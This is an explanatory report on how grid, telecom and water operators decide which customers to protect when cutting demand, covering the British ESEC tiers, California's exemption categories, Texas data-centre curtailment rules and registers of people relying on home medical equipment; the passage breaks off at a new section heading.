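# Protected customers and priority rules when automated systems cut demand in power, telecoms and water networks

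## Why power, telephone and water networks sometimes cut off demand

Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting some electricity customers so that demand fits the available supply. Grid operators rarely do it. *Load Shed*, a public explainer from PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, describes it as a last resort after appeals to use less power and voltage reductions have failed. Telephone and water companies also face shortages, and they slow or cut off some users to keep the network working for the rest. In all three industries, people have to decide which users to spare, usually including hospitals and emergency services, and then carry out that decision using switches, valves or software.

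### Why supply and demand have to match

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so generators have to produce power at the same rate as customers use it. Grid frequency shows whether they do. It is the number of times the current flows back and forth each second, which in Britain is 50, or 50 hertz (Hz). As Bialek explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026), frequency depends on the speed of the rotors, the heavy spinning parts of conventional generators. When customers draw more power than the generators put in, the rotors' energy of motion makes up the difference, so the rotors slow down and frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, frequency rises. Since frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, control room operators can tell from one figure whether supply matches demand across a whole country.

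In Britain, that control room belongs to the National Energy System Operator (NESO). It must routinely keep frequency within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz, and NESO's *What is frequency?* gives a tighter working target of 0.2 Hz. If frequency falls far below these limits, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage. The loss of supply makes frequency fall faster, which can disconnect more generators and eventually black out the whole grid.

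Cutting off a few customers early enough stops a power failure from spiralling. On 9 August 2019, the Hornsea offshore wind farm and the gas-fired power station at Little Barford lost a combined total of more than 1,400 megawatts in under a minute. Grid operators generally carry enough reserve to cover the loss of their largest single source, but this loss was larger. According to the UK Energy Research Centre's (UKERC's) early account, *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* (2019), frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, automatic equipment disconnected a first group of customers (nominally 5% of demand), and frequency was back near 50 Hz within ten minutes of the first loss. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), over a million customers were without power for nearly an hour. The disconnected circuits seem to have included supplies to railway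 signalling, and the trains took much longer to recover than the grid did.

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. In *28 April 2025 Blackout*, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, ranks it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. According to Bialek, 55 million people lost supply, and full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. In *When the lights went out*, Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues (2025) describe the Portuguese health service that day, partly from their own work in its situation rooms. Five hours into the blackout, major hospitals were reporting dangerously low generator fuel. The emergency number was unreachable for a time. Several hospitals lost water when electric pumps failed, and affected units could not perform dialysis.

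The death toll is uncertain. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) estimate 167 excess deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the two days after, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no clear excess in Portugal, or in either country over the full week. One explanation they offer is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

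These two events are not directly comparable, because the Iberian grid failed from excessive voltage, not a shortage of generation. Automatic load shedding operated in Spain and Portugal, but Bialek reports that it raised the voltage further and that blocking it would not have saved the grid. Load shedding mainly helps when supply is too low or lines are overloaded. The Iberian case is still good evidence of how a total collapse affects protected customers. Once the whole grid is down, being on a protected list does not help a hospital, which has to rely on its own generator and the fuel it has on site. Operators therefore put the survival of the network ahead of supplying any single customer.

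### Ordered cuts and automatic cuts

When operators foresee a shortage, they order cuts and usually rotate them. Rotating power cuts, also called rota disconnections or rolling blackouts, are planned disconnections that move from one group of customers to the next, so that no group is off for very long. Each turn usually lasts 15 minutes to an hour according to PJM, and a nominal three hours in British plans. In its *Grid Code GC0176 Authority decision* (2026), the British energy regulator Ofgem approved a new protocol for rotating cuts. The protocol covers only shortages with at least eight hours' warning, because local companies need that time to rearrange their networks. When there is less warning, NESO can tell local companies to shed up to 20% of demand at five minutes' notice.

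Some failures happen too quickly for anyone to order a cut in demand. In Iberia, less than a minute and a half passed between the first generator disconnections and the total blackout. Automatic under-frequency load shedding, called UFLS in North America and low frequency demand disconnection (LFDD) in Britain, is designed for sudden losses of supply on that timescale. Relays on the local networks measure frequency and open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second when it falls below a set value. The relays respond only to frequency, so whether they cut off a hospital or a railway signal box depends on which circuits engineers fitted them to, perhaps years earlier.

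When a cut is ordered, the system operator instructs the local network company to carry it out. In Britain, NESO instructs the distribution network operators, the regional companies whose lines reach homes and businesses. In the United States, a regional operator such as PJM typically gives the order and the local utility disconnects customers, according to the American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding*. This split makes sense because the system operator can work out how many megawatts must be cut, while the local company knows which circuit feeds which hospital.

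Under the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), ministers can respond to a long shortage by directing rotating cuts lasting days or weeks. They decide the level and duration on advice from the industry, and NESO turns the decision into timed schedules for the local companies.

### Shortages on telephone and water networks

During a power cut, a telephone network runs short of capacity to carry calls in two stages. First it becomes congested, because many people call at once while only some routes are working. Then the backup batteries at the mast sites run out, as an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain explained after the Iberian blackout. *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), a study by the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that about 20% of UK mast sites had backup power for at least an hour and 5% for at least six hours. Ofcom estimated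 that around two thirds of people could still make an emergency call in a power cut of up to about an hour, partly because a handset can use any available network for such a call. Phone companies can respond to congestion by ranking calls, so that an ambulance controller gets a free channel before other callers, but this does not help a caller whose nearest working mast has lost power.

Water runs short more slowly because utilities keep treated water in tanks and reservoirs, so taps keep running for some time after a treatment works or pumping station stops. As the stored water runs down, pressure falls, and customers on high ground or at the far end of the pipes tend to lose supply first, whoever they are. Goiana-da-Silva and colleagues report a partly similar pattern in the Portuguese hospitals that lost water in 2025, where the trouble was worst in older buildings and at higher elevations.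 Very low pressure can also let contaminated water into leaking pipes, so utilities have a health reason to ration before the tanks are empty. They can lower the pressure across a district or close valves to part of it, and either measure affects every building on those pipes, including any clinic.

### The main terms, in one house

Most load-shedding terms can be explained with the example of a house running on a small generator. The family wants 5 kilowatts, but the generator supplies only 3. Someone in the house depends on an oxygen concentrator, a bedside machine that needs mains power.

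The fuse box can switch off only whole circuits, not single sockets. Each circuit corresponds to a **feeder**, a distribution circuit that serves many customers and is usually the smallest part of the grid an operator can switch off remotely. The concentrator corresponds to a **protected customer**, one that is kept supplied where possible while others are cut off. To keep the concentrator running, the family has to leave the whole upstairs circuit on, including the television. The television corresponds to **associated load**, the unprotected customers who stay supplied because they share a feeder with a protected one.

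Suppose the upstairs circuit takes 1 kilowatt. The family keeps another kilowatt's worth of circuits on an automatic cut-out, in case the generator suddenly falters. Those circuits have to stay on until then, or the cut-out would have nothing to cut. The remaining 3 kilowatts are the **rotation pool**, the demand left for rotating cuts after excluding protected feeders and feeders reserved for automatic shedding. The family divides the pool into three equal sets of circuits and keeps two of them off at any time. Each set is a **load block**, a group of feeders that operators disconnect and reconnect together. Protecting some circuits always means the others are off more of the time. Here, each circuit in the pool is off two thirds of the time, instead of the two fifths it would have been if all 5 kilowatts had taken turns.

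The British protocol that Ofgem approved divides demand in a similar way. Up to 10% belongs to protected sites, 20% stays in reserve for emergency orders, and 70% is subject to rotating cuts. **Embedded generation**, meaning small power sources connected to the distribution network, can make a cut save less than expected. If solar panels feed into the garage circuit, switching off the garage also loses their output.

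Suppose an automatic controller runs the fuse box. The family could give it a **hard constraint**, a limit it may not break whatever it would gain by doing so, that keeps the upstairs circuit on. Or they could use a **penalty**, an amount subtracted from the controller's objective (the score it is built to raise) to discourage an action. Say the controller earns one point for every hour that an ordinary circuit is on and loses ten for every hour that the upstairs circuit is off. In this house, the penalty is large enough to keep the upstairs circuit on, because turning it off frees enough power for only one or two others. In a building where turning off that circuit would keep eleven others running, the controller would gain eleven points an hour and lose ten, so it would turn off the concentrator.

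A **strict priority order**, or lexicographic order, is a ranking in which no benefit to a lower rank can justify a loss to a higher one. With the concentrator first, the freezer second and everything else third, no number of lit rooms can outweigh the concentrator. If the generator drops to half a kilowatt, it can no longer carry the upstairs circuit. Under a hard constraint, the problem is then **infeasible**, meaning that no action satisfies every constraint, and the controller's next action depends on what its designer wrote for that case. Under a strict priority order, the controller saves the freezer. A person in the house would do better than either rule by unplugging the television upstairs. Similarly, UK Government policy requires protected sites to reduce their own consumption, as far as is reasonably practicable, to what their critical function needs.

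Procedures written for people are looser than any of these rules. ESEC obliges network operators to use "reasonable endeavours" to keep protected sites on. If there is too little power even for those sites, the operators have discretion, with priority for preserving life and preventing disasters. An experienced engineer can work with that wording, but a designer who wants software to follow it has to choose a constraint, a penalty or a ranking first. The same applies to an **AI controller**, a system with a learned component that chooses or recommends actions on physical infrastructure. Conventional automation already does part of the work of cutting demand. In 2021 Austin Energy, the city utility in Austin, Texas, had an automated system with manual inputs for scheduling its cuts, according to the American Public Power Association.

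### Protection from disconnection and priority in repair

Many British households with medical needs are on the Priority Services Register, through which energy companies offer extra help. National Grid, which runs some of the local networks, tells customers that these homes would still lose power in turn during planned rota cuts, although people often assume that being on a priority list prevents this. Exempt sites include air traffic control centres and some major hospitals, and organisations have to apply for exemption.

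Protection from disconnection applies when the local lines work but there is too little power to go round, whereas priority in repair applies when something has broken. ESEC expressly excludes the day-to-day repair of damaged networks, so a hospital's protected status under ESEC does not help if a storm brings down its line. American telecoms policy also has separate services for congestion and repair. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) lists two services that put a subscriber's calls first on congested networks, one for landlines and one for mobiles. A third, Telecommunications Service Priority, covers the installation and repair of circuits.

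Some utilities, such as Lincoln Electric System in Nebraska, give the same critical facilities higher priority both in load shedding and in restoration after an outage. A single list is simpler to maintain, but load shedding and restoration can call for different rankings. A water treatment works that can run fully on its own generator would not normally qualify for protection under ESEC, because it can keep operating through a three-hour cut. If a storm cuts off its mains power for days, the same works may belong near the top of the repair list so that power returns before the generator runs out of fuel.

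## Deciding which customers are protected

Every site on a protected list makes power cuts longer or more frequent for everyone else, so the people who draw up the list have to turn most applicants down. In Britain, government departments sponsor individual sites, and protected demand is about a tenth of the total. California's regulator instead exempted whole classes of customer, including every hospital, until one large utility had only about 41% of its load left for rotating cuts.

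### The British tiers

The UK Government published the current version of ESEC, its code for long electricity shortages, on 13 April 2026, after a review it launched in 2023. To get on the protected list, a site normally has to belong to one of four tiers and provide a service the code designates for that tier.

| Tier | Harm that justifies protection | Examples of designated services | Backing the site needs |
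|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disruption of the energy system, or a worse shortage | Power stations, key network sites, gas terminals and compressor stations | NESO advises on any additional sites |
| 1 | Major risk to lives within a short time | Major trauma centres, burns centres, acute hospitals with emergency departments and intensive care | Letter from the health department or a devolved government |
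| 2 | Serious and prolonged harm to public health, essential services or national security | Ambulance and fire control rooms, blood processing, large care homes, water and sewage works, prisons, major airports, some data centres | Letter from the responsible department or a devolved government |
| 3 | Repairs costing at least 10% of the value of the site's fixed tangible assets, or more than 12 hours to return to service | Ceramics, glass, paper, steel and metals | Independent financial assessment |

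Tier 0 covers the energy system itself because a gas compressor station that loses power can leave a power station short of fuel, which worsens the power shortage for everyone.

The tier numbers mainly determine who may apply for protection and what evidence they need. The UK Government's code does not require operators to cut all Tier 3 sites before any Tier 2 sites, so software that treats Tiers 0 to 3 as a strict priority order would be adding a rule. If power runs short even for protected sites, Tier 3 sites may have to drop to the minimum load that avoids damage to major plant. Beyond that, network operators use their discretion.

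A site that provides a designated service is not automatically protected. Hospitals qualify "as agreed" with the health authorities, and the examples are all large acute sites, so a small community hospital would probably not qualify. A site outside the designated services can still ask its department for protection as an exception if it can show that losing power would have a significant impact.

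Once a site has its letter or financial assessment, the local network operator applies two further tests. The first concerns standby generation, and the second requires the site to have its own feeder or be on one where protecting it would keep only a small amount of other load switched on. This division of labour is sensible because health officials know which hospitals matter most and network engineers know how much demand reduction would be lost by protecting each one. If a site fails the operator's tests, the operator advises it to buy a generator or pay for its own feeder. If the site refuses both, the operator can refer the case to the energy department, which may order an exceptional listing in writing. The site stays off the list while the department decides.

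In return for protection, listed sites must reduce their consumption during rotating cuts to what the protected function needs, unless they are of national or regional importance and agreed an exemption when they applied. They must also keep records of their consumption and give them to the energy department if asked. Enforcement therefore happens after the event and relies on the site's own records, so it would not help control room operators who need to reduce demand during the shortage.

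Every two years the network operator writes to each site to check that it still qualifies, and removes sites that do not reply. Sites must also report changes in their activities or contact details immediately, and the operator sends the whole list to the energy department once a year. Removing sites that do not reply keeps the list short, but a hospital could lose protection because the letter went to someone who had left. Anyone automating this step would do well to have a person telephone a Tier 1 site before the software removes it from the list.

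ESEC aims to keep protected demand at a "manageable level" but sets no explicit cap on the list. The implicit limit is roughly 10% of demand, because operators divide unprotected demand into 18 load blocks of about 5% each.

### California's categories

California's system began with the oil embargo of 1973, which made fuel for power stations scarce and expensive. A drought the following year reduced hydroelectric output. According to a history by the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's investor-owned utilities, a 1974 change in the law required a plan for sharing out scarce electricity. The Commission adopted a set of priorities in 1976 and revised it in 1980, exempting police, fire services, prisons, national defence, some hospitals and others. It wanted to spread the burden fairly, without basing the order of cuts directly on economic production.

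The Commission also required each utility to keep 40% of peak load available for rotation, so that up to 20% of customers could be off at a time, for 60 to 90 minutes each. If a utility kept only that minimum and cut the full 20%, each circuit in the pool would be off half the time.

The list grew during the power crisis of 2001. The version in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Opinion* (2001), from May of that year, exempts:

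- police, fire, prison and national defence services
- all hospitals
- telephone and other communication utilities, as far as public health, welfare and security depend on them
- navigation, traffic control and landing facilities for commercial air and sea transport
- electricity facilities and the fuel supplies that keep the power system running
- broadcasters that carry emergency information
- urban rail systems, as far as safety requires and the Commission agrees

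Some exemptions were conditional. Water and sewage utilities had no standing protection, but they could request it during an emergency such as a fire. The Commission refused them a blanket exemption after the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) pointed out that it would affect more than a thousand additional circuits in its territory alone. A customer could also earn an exemption by guaranteeing that its whole circuit would cut demand by as much as the rotating blackouts were achieving, in steps of 5% up to 15%, which saved the grid the same amount without blacking out that circuit. Police and fire authorities could order a utility to restore a circuit when danger was imminent, but only in coordination with the state's grid operator, because local officials cannot know how close the whole system is to collapse.

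Exemptions for health facilities added up quickly in California. In April 2001 the California Public Utilities Commission extended protection to hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, and it later added licensed skilled nursing facilities. By the Commission's figures, exempting the small hospitals removed 107 circuits at PG&E and reduced the load available for rotation from 51.0% to 46.4%. Exempting the nursing facilities removed another 130 circuits and reduced it to 40.6%, which the Commission called "precariously close" to the limit.

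If PG&E had to cut a tenth of its load continuously, a customer in a pool with 51% of load would be off about 20% of the time (10 divided by 51). In a pool with 40.6%, that would rise to about 25%. Protecting the small hospitals and nursing facilities therefore made outages about a quarter longer for everyone left in the pool. The 40% floor set a hard limit on the protected list and gave the Commission a reason to refuse applicants with good but insufficient cases.

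### Ranking thousands of applicants

In May 2001 the Commission created Category M, for "limited other customers" who had to be exempted to protect public health and safety. It did not accept applications from households, partly because it saw no evidence that their outages endangered anyone beyond the individual customer, and partly because each exemption took a whole circuit out of rotation. Two commissioners dissented, calling the order "a cruel hoax on ratepayers". They expected far more than the estimated 10,000 applications and argued that the wiring did not allow customers to be exempted one at a time.

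Slightly fewer than 10,000 customers applied by the deadline. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Opinion on Category M Exemptions from Rotating Outages* (2001) counts 9,522 complete applications. The Commission's consultant, Exponent, scored each one on how severe the harm to health would be, how likely it was, and how many people it would affect. Exponent assessed these factors for cuts of under two hours and of two to four hours, and weighted the results by the probability of each duration.

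The scores relied on applicants' own reports, so Exponent added several checks. It sorted applicants into 42 types of business and interviewed those whose scores lay more than four standard deviations from their group's average. If one of them could not justify a high score, Exponent lowered it to the upper end of the group's range. A panel of people who knew these industries but had not applied ranked the risks separately. Exponent also reviewed the top 2,000 applications individually against 17 screening criteria. Restaurants worried about spoiled food dropped down the list because health rules already prohibit selling it. So did applicants worried about traffic control where drivers could follow the ordinary rules of the road.

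After this screening, 404 applicants remained eligible, about 4% of the total. Exponent also found 51 police, fire and prison applicants that belonged in an existing category.

The ranking underrated nursing facilities and dialysis centres. The panel judged them the riskiest places to lose power, yet most scored low based on their own answers. Exponent suggested that some may have been afraid to admit danger because of legal liability, while other kinds of applicant exaggerated. It also noted that these facilities had fewer people at risk than some emergency and communications services. The second explanation suggests a problem with the formula as well as the data. When a score includes the number of people affected, a small risk to thousands can outrank a grave risk to twenty dialysis patients. Giving strict priority to immediate danger to life would prevent this.

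The Commission later protected nursing facilities as a class and used the state's licensing records to decide which buildings counted. The utilities had proposed those records because they wanted a single, objective source. The Commission agreed, reasoning that industry codes may let businesses classify themselves. Where an outside body already inspects and licenses a type of site, its register is probably better evidence than an applicant's own account of its importance.

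Category M expired in September 2003, and the California Public Utilities Commission did not renew it. In its decision, the Commission described the process as expensive and burdensome, though reasonable in an emergency. It also wanted businesses to have a reason to make themselves safe during outages, which a permanent exemption would have removed.

### Whether a generator should count against a site

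The case for a generator test is that protection is scarce and should go to customers who cannot protect themselves. In the Category M ranking, a site scored lower if its own generation could cover all its critical health and safety needs for more than two hours. The California Public Utilities Commission saw little reason for other customers to bear longer cuts to protect such a site. California's utilities also had to assess the backup generation of customers already on the essential list and consider removing those that had enough.

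Hospitals were an exception, and nursing facilities later became another. The California Public Utilities Commission had concluded that the state's minimum standards for hospital generators did not ensure a safe and reliable enough supply. Some Portuguese hospitals reported dangerously low fuel five hours into the 2025 blackout, which supports that view. A generator may also fail to start, or may supply only part of the building.

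A simple generator test, which protects only sites without backup, also penalises preparation. If one of two similar laboratories buys a generator and the other does not, only the second is protected. ESEC largely avoids this problem by requiring a site without standby generation to show that it cannot install any, and by letting a site that has some qualify if it cannot provide its essential service on that alone. Tier 0 and Tier 1 sites may be excused from explaining why they cannot install a generator, so this requirement applies mainly to sites where a failure would be less immediately deadly.

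California's Office of Ratepayer Advocates, which represented customers' interests before the Commission, proposed protecting small hospitals and nursing facilities only if they installed generation or reduced their peak demand by 20%. The Commission refused, partly because a nursing home that managed a 19% reduction would then count as non-essential. San Diego Gas & Electric argued more broadly that a customer is either essential or not, whatever equipment it owns. That is reasonable if "essential" describes the customer's value to the community, but protection has to depend on the effects of a power cut, which are very different for a customer with a working generator.

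This evidence supports a generator test for most sites, but not for acute hospitals. The test should compare how long a site's generator has been proven to run at full critical load with the longest cut in the plan. California's two-hour threshold suited cuts of 60 to 90 minutes but would be too short for Britain's nominal three-hour cuts, which can recur over several days.

### Costly plant and data centres

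Britain protects some factories solely because of the losses a power cut would cause them. Some industrial processes cannot stop safely at short notice, and the damage can last far longer than the shortage. Protecting these factories can also take little power, because Tier 3 sites must reduce their consumption to the level that prevents damage. Keeping a furnace hot, for example, usually takes less power than running the whole factory.

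In 2001, California's Energy Commission wanted essential status for any customer that could make a compelling case of economic damage. The California Public Utilities Commission rejected the idea. It agreed with PG&E that requests would overwhelm everyone involved, since almost every customer loses money in a power cut. Instead, customers that could show major economic damage were to get an individual warning where circumstances allowed. They would stay in the rotation pool, but a warning may be enough for a plant that can shut down safely in an hour.

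The British thresholds resolve much of PG&E's objection, because an ordinary shop or office would lose far less than a tenth of its fixed assets. But the cost test is proportional, so a small pottery could qualify with modest damage while a huge steelworks with a much larger loss would not. The alternative test, more than 12 hours to return to service, is looser and could admit plants that suffer no lasting damage. It appears in the code's table of tiers but not in its general statement of the grounds for protection, which includes only the 10% cost test.

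The importance of a data centre depends on whose computers are inside. ESEC allows protection for data centres that are "vital to the operation of Essential Services", with sponsorship from the technology department. The argument for protecting them is that keeping the power on in an ambulance control room achieves little if the data centre that runs its dispatch software has lost power.

One argument against protecting large data centres is that they usually have standby generators, so many should fail the generator test. Another is that they can use a great deal of power. Fifteen data centres of 75 megawatts each would need about as much as the 1,150 megawatts that PG&E took out of rotation to protect nursing facilities. A data centre may also serve hundreds of tenants, only one of which is an emergency service. If the operator does not control, or even know, what each tenant is running,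 it may find it hard to reduce consumption to what the protected function needs. A department would therefore need to ask how much of the load supports the essential service and whether that work can move to another site. If the operator cannot answer, there is little basis for protecting the whole building.

### Customers cut first

Before rotating outages among ordinary homes, operators can cut power to customers who have accepted a less secure supply. In California, utilities had to exhaust voluntary conservation and cuts to interruptible customers, who sign up to programmes that let the utility curtail them, before starting rotating outages. In June 2026, the US federal energy regulator approved a newer version aimed at data centres (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). The service, from the regional grid operator Southwest Power Pool, connects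 large customers quickly on condition that it can cut their power when the grid is under strain.

Texas has put some of this into law. When the governor signed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, Utility Dive reported that data centres and other large, non-critical users would have to accept curtailment when the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, sheds load. Requests to ERCOT for large new connections totalled 189 gigawatts, nearly 69% of it from data centres, according to *Texas Senate Bill 6*, a presentation by an attorney at the state's utility commission (Van Winkle, 2025).

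The broadest rule in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires local utilities to have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, to curtail customers that connect at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025. These customers, which can include data centres, take power straight from the high-voltage network, so opening the feeders that serve homes does not affect them. The procedure applies during firm load shed, when ordinary customers are also losing power, and the law does not say that the newly connected customers must be cut off first. It exempts critical industrial loads and critical gas facilities, but has no separate exemption for a data centre that supports emergency services.

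In Texas, some large sites with substantial backup generation face earlier cuts. The rule applies to new or expanded connections above 75 megawatts, a threshold the state commission may lower, if on-site generators that cannot export to the grid can supply at least half of the site's demand. Once ERCOT has used all its available market services except those that respond to frequency, it may have the utility require the site to run its generators or cut its load. In Britain an adequate generator keeps most sites off the protected list, while in Texas it can put a very large site among the first to be cut. Both rules direct cuts to sites where they should do the least harm. The Texas rule gives developers some reason to install generators that cover just under half of demand. It also does not override emissions limits, which may restrict how long the generators can run.

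New data centres that share a site with an existing power station may also lose power early. The state commission may attach conditions to such arrangements, and Van Winkle reported that ERCOT would recommend curtailing these loads before other firm customers. The developers of a data centre at the Goodnight wind farm disputed how far those conditions could go. According to the law firm White & Case, they argued that ERCOT should be able to curtail only enough load to replace the generation their project had taken from the grid. Under this reading, a 300-megawatt data centre that removed 50 megawatts of generation from the grid would have had to cut its demand by only 50 megawatts in an emergency. ERCOT objected that a developer could then pair a very large data centre with a small generator and shield most of its load from curtailment.

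The commission sided with ERCOT on 24 July 2026. Wilden (2026) writes in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the final order could become an early template for similar projects. The order requires rapid curtailment in grid emergencies and limits the site's participation in programmes that pay customers to reduce demand.

Senate Bill 6 also provides for a voluntary service that pays customers with loads of at least 75 megawatts to cut demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut back when prices rise cannot join, presumably because ERCOT would be paying for reductions it would have got anyway.

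Many of the operating details were still unsettled in autumn 2026. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that the state commission adopted its standards for connecting large loads on 18 September, after dropping a non-refundable fee from its March proposal and extending the deadlines. In August, the governor had ordered a pause on new data centre connections while the state audited a queue that had reached 474 gigawatts.

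The order of cuts was at an earlier stage. The agenda for ERCOT's *SB6 Large Load Curtailment* (2026), a workshop on 6 October, included proposed curtailment blocks, their sequence and draft changes to the market rules. ERCOT was also developing software to send the curtailment instructions. According to a June presentation (ERCOT, 2026), the first release would cover data centres that share a site with a power station, and a later release would add data centres with backup generation and customers that volunteer for early curtailment.

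## Protecting people who rely on medical equipment at home

Electricity companies in several countries keep registers of customers who use ventilators, oxygen concentrators and other medical equipment at home. Registered customers get warnings, practical help and some protection against disconnection for debt. Registration, including on Britain's Priority Services Register, generally does not keep the power on during a shortage, because the home shares a feeder with hundreds of others and loses power when they do.

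The main obstacle to protecting these homes is that they are spread across the whole network. UK Power Networks runs the local grids in London and in the east and south-east of England. In *Extra support for people reliant on electricity for medical reasons*, published in January 2024, it counted around 120,000 people who rely daily on such equipment. The company serves 8.3 million homes and businesses, according to Mitchell's *Power Protect* (2024), so about one connection in 70 has a dependent customer. If these customers were spread evenly, a feeder with 1,000 connections would have about 14 of them, and protecting every feeder that serves even one would leave almost nothing to cut.

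### What registration provides

Private homes cannot become protected sites under ESEC. Staffordshire County Council's *Health and Social Care Professionals Briefing Note* (December 2022) says this is because homes are not critical national infrastructure.

British network operators give people on the Priority Services Register advance notice of planned cuts, such as those for engineering works. In an emergency, they can also provide heating, cooking facilities or accommodation, according to *Extra help for customers* by the Energy Networks Association, which represents the network companies. The association says registration does not guarantee supply or speed up restoration.

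Both kinds of help are weaker in a national shortage. The UK Government asks network operators only to make "reasonable efforts" to give adequate notice of rotating cuts. Staffordshire told health workers that operators could not call, text or email every customer in advance, that some cuts might come with no warning, and that support for people on the register might be more limited. More limited support is plausible because a company can send staff and heaters to one storm-hit district, but a rota affects every district in turn.

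In Texas, customers can apply for critical care or chronic condition status. The application form, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *PUC Critical Care Form* (2024), states that neither status guarantees a continuous supply and that people who need one must arrange their own backup. Utilities can still disconnect customers with either status for unpaid bills, but the commission's *Substantive Rules Applicable to Electric Service Providers* (2018) give those customers certain protections first.

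Other Texas documents could give a different impression. A reliability rule in the *Texas Administrative Code* defines "critical loads" to include customers with life-sustaining equipment at home, alongside hospitals and fire stations. Pogo Energy, an electricity retailer, promises critical care customers in its *PUCT Notice* advance notice of planned load shedding and priority in restoration after unplanned outages. Bartlett Electric Cooperative's *Load Shed Letter from BEC* offers similar help only to non-residential sites. A patient who moved between the two companies could reasonably misjudge how much protection the same status provides.

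California's Medical Baseline programme is mainly a discount. Households with qualifying equipment or conditions get an extra allowance of energy at the lowest price, and utilities give them additional warnings before shutting off lines to prevent wildfires. Enrolled homes are still subject to rotating outages, consistent with the state commission's refusal in 2001 to consider exempting households.

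Australian customers get stronger legal protection, but it also has a gap during load shedding. According to *Customers using life support equipment*, from the government price comparison site Energy Made Easy, energy companies must not disconnect a registered home "for any reason" and must give at least four days' notice of a planned interruption. These duties cover disconnection by a retailer, for debt, for example, and planned work by a distributor. They do not give the distributor a way to keep one home supplied when it disconnects a whole feeder. Powercor, a distributor in the state of Victoria, tells customers in *Load shedding* that it is unlikely to be able to keep power on for individual customers during load shedding.

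Protection from disconnection for debt works more like a hard constraint than any other part of these schemes. In Britain, energy companies have not disconnected anyone for unpaid bills since 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating water, energy and broadband to protect consumers in vulnerable circumstances* (2026). But customers with prepayment meters can still lose power when their credit runs out. Since 2020, Ofgem has required companies to offer extra credit to vulnerable customers at risk of this, and in 2023 it banned the forced installation of prepayment meters for some vulnerable people.

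### Enforcement in Australia

Australian regulators have repeatedly penalised companies for mishandling their registers of life-support customers. According to the Australian Energy Regulator, the Federal Court ordered EnergyAustralia to pay A$12 million in 2022 after the company admitted failing to register thousands of these customers.

In December 2024 the court ordered another retailer, Origin, to pay the same amount for more than 5,000 breaches affecting almost 5,000 customers. According to the AER, Origin failed to register people who had told it about their equipment, failed to inform distributors, and removed homes from the register without the required checks. Some customers went without the legal protections for up to 188 days. Origin disconnected others for up to 66 days. No one died as a result of the breaches.

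Penalties have continued since then. Powershop paid A$542,400 in May 2025 over alleged failures that included not registering customers (AER, 2025). The Victorian regulator later announced a fine of A$276,626 for EnergyAustralia (Essential Services Commission, *EnergyAustralia fined for failing to register life support customers*, 2026). EnergyAustralia had itself reported that, between 2021 and 2025, its procedures for registering customers with several sites were inadequate.

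Most of these failures happened when information had to pass from one company or database to another. A customer tells the retailer, which has to tell the distributor. Some of Origin's breaches also involved contractors it had hired to help it comply. Automating the final decision to disconnect would not have helped a customer whose record never reached the distributor. Anyone who gives a controller a list of medical customers needs to check it against the original sources, because the software cannot protect a home that is missing from the list.

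New national rules will put retailers in charge of all registration and removal from 1 December 2027. The Australian Energy Market Commission made these rules in *Improving life support processes* (2026), which also requires retailers to check customers' details every year. The commission recommends that governments consider a central register, which would remove some of the handovers.

### Who is on the registers and who is missing

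A register that works well for sending warnings can be far too broad for deciding whose power to cut. The National Audit Office reports that 34% of energy customers in Britain were on their supplier's Priority Services Register in 2024-25, up from 16% in 2016-17. Customers can qualify under any of 30 "needs codes", and UK Power Networks lists pensioners and households with children under five among those eligible. Of the more than two million people on the company's register, only 120,000, or about 6%, use medical equipment.

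The National Audit Office notes that the register's codes record people's characteristics instead of their needs. Ofgem has warned that broad eligibility may dilute the register's purpose of keeping people safe. If a load-shedding controller treated every registered home as protected, it would have to spare about a third of households.

Australia's list is shorter, but it is less clear which customers on it are in danger. More than 225,000 customers are registered for life support, and 70,000 of them have no medical confirmation. Two network companies proposed dividing users into critical and assistive groups. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) instead decided to let doctors flag a life-threatening condition, meaning the person would be likely to die or suffer permanent injury if the equipment lost power during a prolonged interruption.

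The flag brings no extra legal protection. The commission wanted to keep the same safeguards for everyone, partly because some people find it harder than others to see a doctor. Equal treatment seems right for warnings and debt, where protecting one more person takes little away from the rest. It would not be enough for load shedding, where an operator that can spare only a few homes has to choose which ones. The commission still expects networks to use the flag when planning for and responding to outages, and distributors will have to publish how they use life-support information.

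A voluntary register can miss most of the people who rely on medical equipment at home. In 2013, US federal officials and the New Orleans health department searched Medicare claims for residents with an oxygen concentrator or a ventilator. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Finne (2025) reports in *HHS emPOWER Program* that the search found 611 people, only eight of whom were on the electricity company's register. Officials visited 191 of the 611 and found that the claims had identified the equipment correctly in 93% of cases, and that 41% of those visited had no emergency plan.

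The pilot led to emPOWER, a programme run by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It now counts more than 4.5 million Medicare beneficiaries who live independently and rely on powered equipment, certain essential health services such as home oxygen, or both.

That figure includes people who would survive a short power cut. According to HHS's *Medicare At-Risk Populations by Geography*, the equipment ranges from ventilators and artificial hearts to electric wheelchairs and beds. The figure includes anyone with a claim for an oxygen concentrator in the past 36 months, some of whom may no longer need one. But the data leave out people without Medicare, including most children, and HHS warns that the data may also undercount at-risk patients who have Medicare. Insurance claims are probably the better way to find people, but someone still has to ask each person how long they can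 manage without power.

### How long batteries last

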